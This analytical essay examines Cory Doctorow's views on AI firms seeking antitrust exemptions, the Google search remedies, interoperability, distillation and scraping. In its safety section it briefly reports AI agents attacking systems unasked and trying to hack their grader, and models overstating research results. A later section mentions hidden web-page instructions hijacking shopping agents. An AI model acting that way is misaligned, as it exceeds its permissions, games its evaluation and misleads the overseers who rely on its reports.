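Doctorow cites earlier deals to show that technology companies would like to stop competing. The best precedent is the no-poach agreements, in which Apple, Google and others secretly promised not to recruit one another's engineers. He also cites the more than $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple, which he calls a bribe to stay out of the search market. The contract itself makes Google the default search engine on Apple's devices, though a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google's default deals illegally protected its monopoly.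 Jedi Blue, an advertising deal between Google and Facebook, is weaker evidence. Doctorow says the two companies' chief executives colluded to rig the market, but in 2022 a judge dismissed a group of states' claim that the deal was an illegal conspiracy.

Doctorow is mistaken about the legal mechanism. He writes that a government convinced of the danger "must" grant the companies a consent decree that absolves them. A consent decree is a lawsuit settlement that a judge enters as an order. In an antitrust case, it normally forbids the conduct the government sued over. The Justice Department used one to end the no-poach agreements. That decree did not protect the companies from other plaintiffs, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a suit by their employees.

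Full immunity from antitrust law would most likely have to come from Congress. The existing Defense Production Act comes close, since it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop private lawsuits. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that these and other existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

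Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Another said that if frontier models are dangerous, the government should regulate them directly before release. The panel was small and informal, but the answers suggest antitrust specialists would resist the outcome Doctorow considers unavoidable.

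### Chinese open-weight models

Doctorow takes his four-month figure from Ars Technica. Even a lag that short can matter because models have been improving quickly. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the same lag holds on METR's tasks, a model four months behind can complete tasks a little under half as long as the leading model can. Some customers will pay for the more capable model, though many won't need to.

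Doctorow exaggerates when he says customers can run these models on "modest, low-powered computers". DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several data-center chips. The versions that fit on a laptop are smaller and weaker. The competitive threat is still real, because a business can rent a server and run the full model without paying an American AI company.

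The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on November 20 that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were using Chinese models, which were cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk and, according to The Record, recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them. The restrictions would be a partial ban of the sort Doctorow expected, but the chairs based them on distrust of China, not on superintelligence. Support for American open models would also bring the frontier companies more competition.

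If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese developers would catch up within months. Anyone who wants a slowdown, whether for safety or profit, therefore needs an answer to Chinese competition. This makes it hard to infer their motive from their answer.

### What the companies asked for

The first of the 2026 proposals was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed on July 28 by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their central request was for government help in making a slowdown possible, not for permission to make private deals.

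Amodei's September essay went further. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wanted those countries' governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The essay did not propose to halt training, so "moratorium" in Doctorow's title overstates his proposal.

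The record supports Doctorow on the antitrust exemption. AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Before that, senators had at one point secured a narrow version in the annual defense policy bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse, as Doctorow would, but they also propose a structure for safety talks, which shows that people can distrust the companies' motives and still want them to discuss safety under supervision.

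The companies have asked for less on open-weight models than he predicted. In a policy paper about the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic called for tighter controls on Chinese developers' access to advanced chips and for disrupting their distillation of American models. Both measures would weaken Anthropic's competitors, but neither would stop an American business from using a Chinese model it had already downloaded.

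The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* describes a less direct threat in an earlier essay by Amodei, which called for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The article compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generics. The comparison is partly apt, because a developer can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A cautious regulator might hold open-weight models to a stricter standard, even if the rule didn't mention them.

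By November the proposal had changed in a way that matters for Doctorow's argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a general pause and wanted to keep export controls on chips. None of his five principles is a ban on open-weight models. Companies that slow down because the law requires it are not conspiring with one another, so that part of the plan wouldn't need an antitrust exemption.

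Such a law could still favor the companies that helped to write it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Testing and audits have fixed costs, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. The waiting period, however, burdens whichever company has the strongest model. If Chinese developers are four months behind, a wait of two or three months could erase at least half of an American leader's lead.

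The government has not acted as Doctorow's last premise requires. The Trump administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", and the FTC's chairman doubted the companies' sincerity. On September 29 the president and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the terms were to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The White House thus accepted superintelligence as a subject for policy but did not grant the truce that Doctorow had written must follow.

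### Whether the fears are sincere

Doctorow calls the warnings about superintelligence "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims and adds only that the result is bad. A company that says its product might destroy humanity is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and employers may pay more attention to that claim than to the warning.

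*On the sincerity of AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist Cal Newport disagreed on the podcast *Better Offline*. Newport said that these executives really believe they are about to create something godlike and are terrified of it, and he pointed to what they had said and done over many years. Amodei's history fits this account, since he was working on AI risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed or had a market position to protect.

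Doctorow conceded that Newport had made a good case, but replied that an AI company can contain both sincere believers and cynics, with each group thinking it is using the other. He compared this to political coalitions whose members want incompatible things, and said the AI coalition had begun to split when Nvidia's best customers called for a slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then started describing AI as ordinary cloud software.

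This is plausible, but it makes the original theory harder to test, because if both sincere and cynical warnings fit the theory, no executive's statement could count against it. Doctorow also doesn't name anyone whose warnings are cynical, or quote internal messages of the kind he had for Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Yet his column the next day ran under a headline with the claim that the AI giants "aren't really scared of their products".

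Whether the warnings are sincere matters less to policy than this dispute suggests. An antitrust exemption would weaken competition just as much if the people asking for it were honest, and a dishonest warning could still be correct. Lawmakers need to know whether the danger is real and whether a proposed rule would reduce it.

### Whether the danger is real

Doctorow's answer to the first question rests on his view of the technology. He calls a language model a "word-guessing program" and mocks the idea that it will wake up if it learns enough words. In his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he compares this idea to expecting a horse to give birth to a locomotive. In an interview with Jacobin, *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he said that older chess programs contained a model of the board and the rules. He said a language model has only statistical relationships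 between the moves in its training data, so it will sometimes put a piece on a square where it already has one.

The chess mistake is real, but it is a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then train it on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The proof passed a computer check that rejects any illegal step, the kind of error Doctorow describes in chess. METR found in November that public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Even if "word-guessing" describes how such a system produces its output, it doesn't limit what that output can achieve.

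The safety argument also doesn't depend on AI becoming conscious. Amodei's main example is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do enormous harm. Some people with no AI company to protect share this fear. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, said in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

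The evidence is weaker for Amodei's other concern, that AI has begun to speed up its own development and could, if unchecked, advance beyond people's ability to control it. The research group Epoch AI reported in October that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The better one achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and both overstated their results. This gives Doctorow a reason to doubt the most urgent forecasts, but not to dismiss the whole danger as invented.

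He has also likened the worry about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should determine what a person does. The comparison works only if the chance is tiny. Governments regularly spend money to prevent disasters with a one percent probability, and Doctorow doesn't estimate the chance himself.

Part of his book strengthens the safety case. He uses "reverse centaur" to mean a person forced to assist a machine, such as a programmer who has to approve more AI-written code than anyone could read. He objects mainly because of what this does to workers. But the programmer is also supposed to notice when an AI system has done something dangerous, and an employer who leaves no time to read the code removes that check.

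## Breakups, interoperability mandates and reverse engineering as remedies for AI

### How Doctorow ranks the remedies

Doctorow judges a remedy partly by how much policing it needs afterwards. A breakup takes years to win, but once a company has sold a business, nobody has to keep checking whether it favors that business over rivals. Blocking a merger has the same advantage and comes sooner. Conditions on a company's conduct are easier to obtain but harder to enforce, because someone has to monitor the company and punish violations. *The worst possible antitrust outcome* (Pluralistic, September 2025) gives this difficulty as the main reason to break up monopolists that lose in court.

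Rivals could use a right to reverse engineer at once, because it requires no trial or supervisor. Doctorow (2026) illustrates this in *New York vs auto-enshittification* with a state law on cars. ("Enshittification" is his word for how platforms attract users, then exploit them to benefit business customers, then exploit those customers too.) From February 27, 2027, companies in New York may not charge car owners extra for software features that run on hardware already in the car. Doctorow calls the law bold but imperfect. If rivals could lawfully unlock such features, he argues, drivers would pay once for the unlocking and New York would have no reason to legislate.

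Khan (2024), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, called for AI remedies that are easy to administer, and recalled a 1956 settlement that let AT&T keep all its businesses but required it to license its existing patents for free. Young, small companies built many inventions on those patents.

For AI itself, Doctorow has proposed much less. In his 2026 posts, he defends scraping, favors labor rights for creative workers, and supports owners who change the software in their devices. He doesn't appear to have worked out a plan for separating cloud companies from model companies, moving chat histories between chatbots or opening up Nvidia's CUDA, though all three would fit his program. One likely reason is that he expects much of the industry to fail. He told a Harvard audience in September that AI was "the money-losingest thing the human race has ever done", as Larkin (2026) reported in *Digital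 life doesn't have to be this way*. He expects models that run on people's own computers to outlast the bubble.

### The Google search remedy

The remedies at issue in the Google search case included a breakup and interoperability mandates, but not reverse engineering. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the exclusive default search engine. He ruled on remedies on September 2, 2025.

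Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini chatbot app. Google also has to supply search results and ads to qualified competitors while they develop their own technology. A technical committee will help to enforce the judgment, which lasts six years. He decided the government's other main requests as follows:

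| Request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | No | Lawful conduct also explained Google's dominance, and Chrome depends on Google's systems |
| Later sale of Android if competition did not recover | No | The government had not shown how a sale would help competition |
| Ban on payments for default placement | Not for now | Phone makers, browser developers and consumers might suffer |
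| Sharing of search index data | Yes, in part and only once | Google's contracts had kept rivals from gathering enough data |
| Sharing of data on searches and clicks | Yes, in part | The same |
| Screens on which users choose a search engine | No | Courts should avoid designing products, and nobody had shown that the screens work |

Generative AI became important between the two trials. No witness in the first trial called chatbots a near-term threat to search, but the first witness in the second trial did. Mehta applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini so that Google couldn't use its dominance in search to win the chatbot market. But AI also made him more willing to let Google keep paying for default placement, on which it had spent more than $26 billion in 2021. AI companies were raising hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thought they could compete with Google better than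 any search company in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He would reconsider banning the payments if competition did not recover.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, objected that Mehta had relied on speculative arguments about generative AI. That is a fair criticism of his ruling on payments, but he let Google keep Chrome for other reasons. The evidence that chatbots were drawing users away from Google was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI-written summaries had raised its US searches by 1.5% to 2%, and its worldwide share of traditional search was still almost 90% in August 2025, according to Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*.

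Doctorow called the outcome a catastrophe. He complained that Google would keep Chrome and Android and could go on paying Apple. He wanted Google to delete the data it had collected about users, and he thought the order to share that data was the worst part. He argued that Google would commit an enormous breach of privacy if it obeyed, and that its rivals would spend a decade in court if it labeled everything useful as "sensitive".

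Doctorow partly overstates the privacy risk. The index data, such as web addresses, the date Google last visited a page and a spam score, reveals nothing about the person searching. The data on searches and clicks can, because rivals need it most for rare searches, which are also the most likely to identify the person who typed them. Leaving those searches out would protect privacy but remove much of the remedy's benefit, so the conflict Doctorow identifies is real.

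Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, praised Mehta's decision as careful and agreed with his refusal to order a breakup. But Doctorow's warning about supervision has held up well. Google has since complained to the court that the government is demanding more than the order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

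Doctorow also bet that Trump's Justice Department would not appeal, and he was wrong. In July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the ruling that lets Google keep paying Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the finding. It argued in October that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The case is still on appeal six years after the government sued, and the two sides have jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

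Attempts at breakups have failed elsewhere too. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising businesses, although she had found that it coerced website publishers into using one of them. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the judges in both Google cases recognized the company's weapons but let it keep them. (His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government.) According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

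### Applying the remedies to AI

Fully separating cloud companies from model companies would take Gemini away from Google's cloud business and force Microsoft and Amazon to give up their own models and their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. That would remove much of the motive for the favoritism and misuse of partners' information that FTC staff feared. But Mehta's practical objections to selling Chrome would apply even more strongly to Gemini, which runs on chips that Google designs. A court would also have to find a violation first, and the FTC's study of the AI partnerships did not find one. Congress could require separation without a trial, as it did in 1906 when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

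An interoperability mandate should be easier to design for chatbots than for social networks. People who leave Facebook need a way to keep in touch with the friends who stay, whereas a chat history is mostly text that any other chatbot can read. A single download may therefore be enough, and the largest chatbots already offer one. Agents are harder to move, so a mandate would help most if it took effect before agents made switching difficult. It would also need strict checks on who requests the data, since a chat history can contain medical questions, legal troubles and passwords.

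In Nvidia's case, interoperability requires software that lets programs written for CUDA run on other companies' chips. Programmers have built some, including ZLUDA, which works on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Repealing anticircumvention law would do little for them, because Nvidia's license terms would still forbid some reverse engineering for this purpose, and any substitute would still have to match code that Nvidia has spent nearly two decades tuning to its own chips. An order modeled on the AT&T settlement might work better. Nvidia could keep CUDA but would have to let anyone imitate it.

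Doctorow (2026), in *Free lunches*, regards persistently high profit margins and market share as the surest sign that something is keeping competitors out. He has the tech giants in mind, but Nvidia fits the description too. But a sudden rise in demand for chips can also keep margins and market share high for a few years, so these signs are only a reason to look for a barrier.

None of these remedies makes computing power cheap. A start-up that could use any cloud or chip and import its users' old chats would still need billions of dollars to train a frontier model. EFF blames the danger of concentration on both the scale of computing that AI requires and barriers to interoperability. It promotes antitrust enforcement and open source AI, and fights laws that block interoperability. Open models spare their users the cost of training, though someone still has to pay to train them.

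### AI tools and locked devices

AI may also help Doctorow's program by making reverse engineering easier. In *Adversarial interoperability is a team sport*, Doctorow (2026) describes people who change the software in devices they own by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. His examples, drawn from reporting by Jason Koebler of 404 Media, include smart TVs without advertisements or surveillance and discontinued devices that owners have got working again.

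Much of this builds on replacement software that hobbyists had already written. Installing it used to take skill and patience, but an AI tool can look up each error in old forum discussions and keep adjusting until the software works. Doctorow compares this to the work of Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Getting Linux running took him weeks in the late 1990s, and Canonical has since reduced the job to a few clicks. Some owners went further and had AI write a new operating system for a device, including a way around the manufacturer's lock.

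Doctorow welcomes this because he has always liked tools that let amateurs control their own computers. Pluralistic's *AI and amateurism* (June 2026) places vibe coding in the same tradition as HyperCard, an early Apple program that let people without training build their own software. But he is "deeply alarmed" by vibe-coded software in commercial products, partly because a program that runs well for one person may fail when millions use it.

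Doctorow doesn't think homemade fixes solve the problem, and he still wants anticircumvention law repealed. If selling tools that bypass locks were legal, companies could hire programmers and designers to make them simple enough for everyone, which hobbyists working under threat of lawsuits and prosecution can't do. An owner who bypasses a lock at home may be breaking the law, but the manufacturer will probably never find out. A company selling the same fix is easy to find and sue. AI therefore helps individual owners bypass locks without creating the competitors that he expects to discipline manufacturers.

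Pluralistic rejects the objection that this is theft of intellectual property, arguing that by the same logic it would be theft to put another company's laces in a pair of Nike shoes. The comparison addresses property but not safety. Bad replacement software can leave a device open to attack, and in a car or a medical device it can injure someone. Repeal would let careful companies sell tested alternatives but would also let careless companies into the market, so safety and liability rules would still have to apply.

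In November, Doctorow (2026) raised a different worry in *Personal computing*, asking where the developers of free and open-source software will come from if vibe coding fixes everything. In his October examples, the AI tools worked partly because hobbyists had published their code and discussed their failures in public. Someone who gets a private fix from an AI tool may never learn to program or publish anything others could use.

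### Distillation and shopping agents

Two disputes test how far a right to build on other companies' products should go. Doctorow doesn't appear to have written about either, so his position on them must be inferred.

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, lets a newcomer catch up without permission, as adversarial interoperability does. It can also reduce the computing power a newcomer needs, which the other remedies don't. But distillation is closer to copying a product than to interoperating with it, because the new model imitates the old one's abilities without connecting to it or helping its users leave.

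Companies have less reason to spend billions on a model if rivals can acquire much of its ability cheaply. Google made a similar argument against sharing its data. Mehta took it seriously but expected competition to keep Google investing, and he narrowed the order to protect what Google's engineers had created, a limit that distillation lacks. But the frontier AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, which weakens their objection to distillation. Their terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and repealing anticircumvention law would not change those terms.

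Another objection is that a distilled model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and if its developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. But a model trained from scratch can be just as dangerous, so a rule about dangerous models would address the risk more directly than a ban on distillation.

Amazon's suit against Perplexity is closer to Doctorow's usual examples. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that the agent concealed its identity and put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same permissions as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts, and an appeals court soon paused the order.

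Facebook's old MySpace tool also logged in as the user, and Doctorow describes it approvingly. He would probably notice, too, that an agent can ignore the advertisements Amazon sells. But Amazon is relying on computer-crime law. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to enter Facebook accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Doctorow's program would have to change that law as well.

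Amazon's security concern is reasonable. Hidden instructions on a web page can trick an AI agent into acting against its user, and an agent with a saved credit card can do expensive damage. If agents had to identify themselves, Amazon could watch for attacks, but it could also block every competitor's agent. A fair rule would require identification and allow blocking only for a specific security reason. Somebody would then have to judge those reasons, which is the supervision Doctorow hoped to avoid.

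### Scraping

Companies have begun to use anticircumvention law against scraping. Google sued SerpApi, which copies Google's search results for other businesses. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201* that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but left Google free to refile. Reddit has sued SerpApi and Perplexity on a similar theory. Stoltz (2026) writes in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that such laws also burden researchers and journalists who need to analyze large amounts of online material.

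Doctorow defends scraping even when it is used to train AI. In *Unpermissioned research* (2026), he argues that creative workers who call it theft are accepting terms of debate that media companies chose. If training is theft, a license makes it legal, and a studio or record label can collect the fee and still replace its workers. He points out that Hollywood studios, not OpenAI, proposed replacing screenwriters with chatbots. He thinks workers should fight for labor rights instead. EFF adds that unnecessary licensing deals between AI companies and large copyright holders make it harder for smaller developers to compete.

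Doctorow's argument is strongest for workers with a union, such as the screenwriters, whose 2023 contract limited how studios could use AI. A freelance illustrator can't strike against an AI company and may have no leverage except copyright. Scraping can also harm people who have nothing to sell. Clearview AI built a face-recognition service for the police from photographs that people had posted online. Doctorow regards privacy as a human right, so the privacy law he favors would have to cover information that anyone can see.

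### Digital sovereignty

Many governments want to depend less on American technology, and some have backed AI data centers for that reason. Doctorow (2026) says in *Load-bearing* that they have picked the wrong technology. He writes that nothing important would collapse if every chatbot disappeared from Canada, Britain, the European Union or the United States, but ministries and companies would stop working if Microsoft 365 did.

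Doctorow's main example is the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost his Microsoft email account after angering Trump. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court itself. Doctorow also writes that the head of Microsoft France admitted the company would secretly spy on French citizens if Trump ordered it. The testimony was milder than this, since a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate in 2025 only that he could not guarantee French data would never reach the US authorities without France's consent.

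Doctorow's thought experiment understates how much people use AI. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, and OpenAI's revenue shows that many customers pay for it. If all AI models vanished, companies that had built their products on them would have nothing to sell, and many programmers would work much more slowly. Most ministries could still operate, so he is probably right that office software matters more today. But AI and office software are becoming harder to separate, since Microsoft now sells AI inside Microsoft 365.

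Switching costs are a better argument for his position than the thought experiment. A government that loses access to one American model can move to another, or run an open-weight model on its own servers, while replacing Microsoft 365 means moving years of documents and retraining the whole staff. But an open-weight model needs chips to run on, so a country worried about being cut off has a reason to own some data centers, even if it never trains a frontier model.
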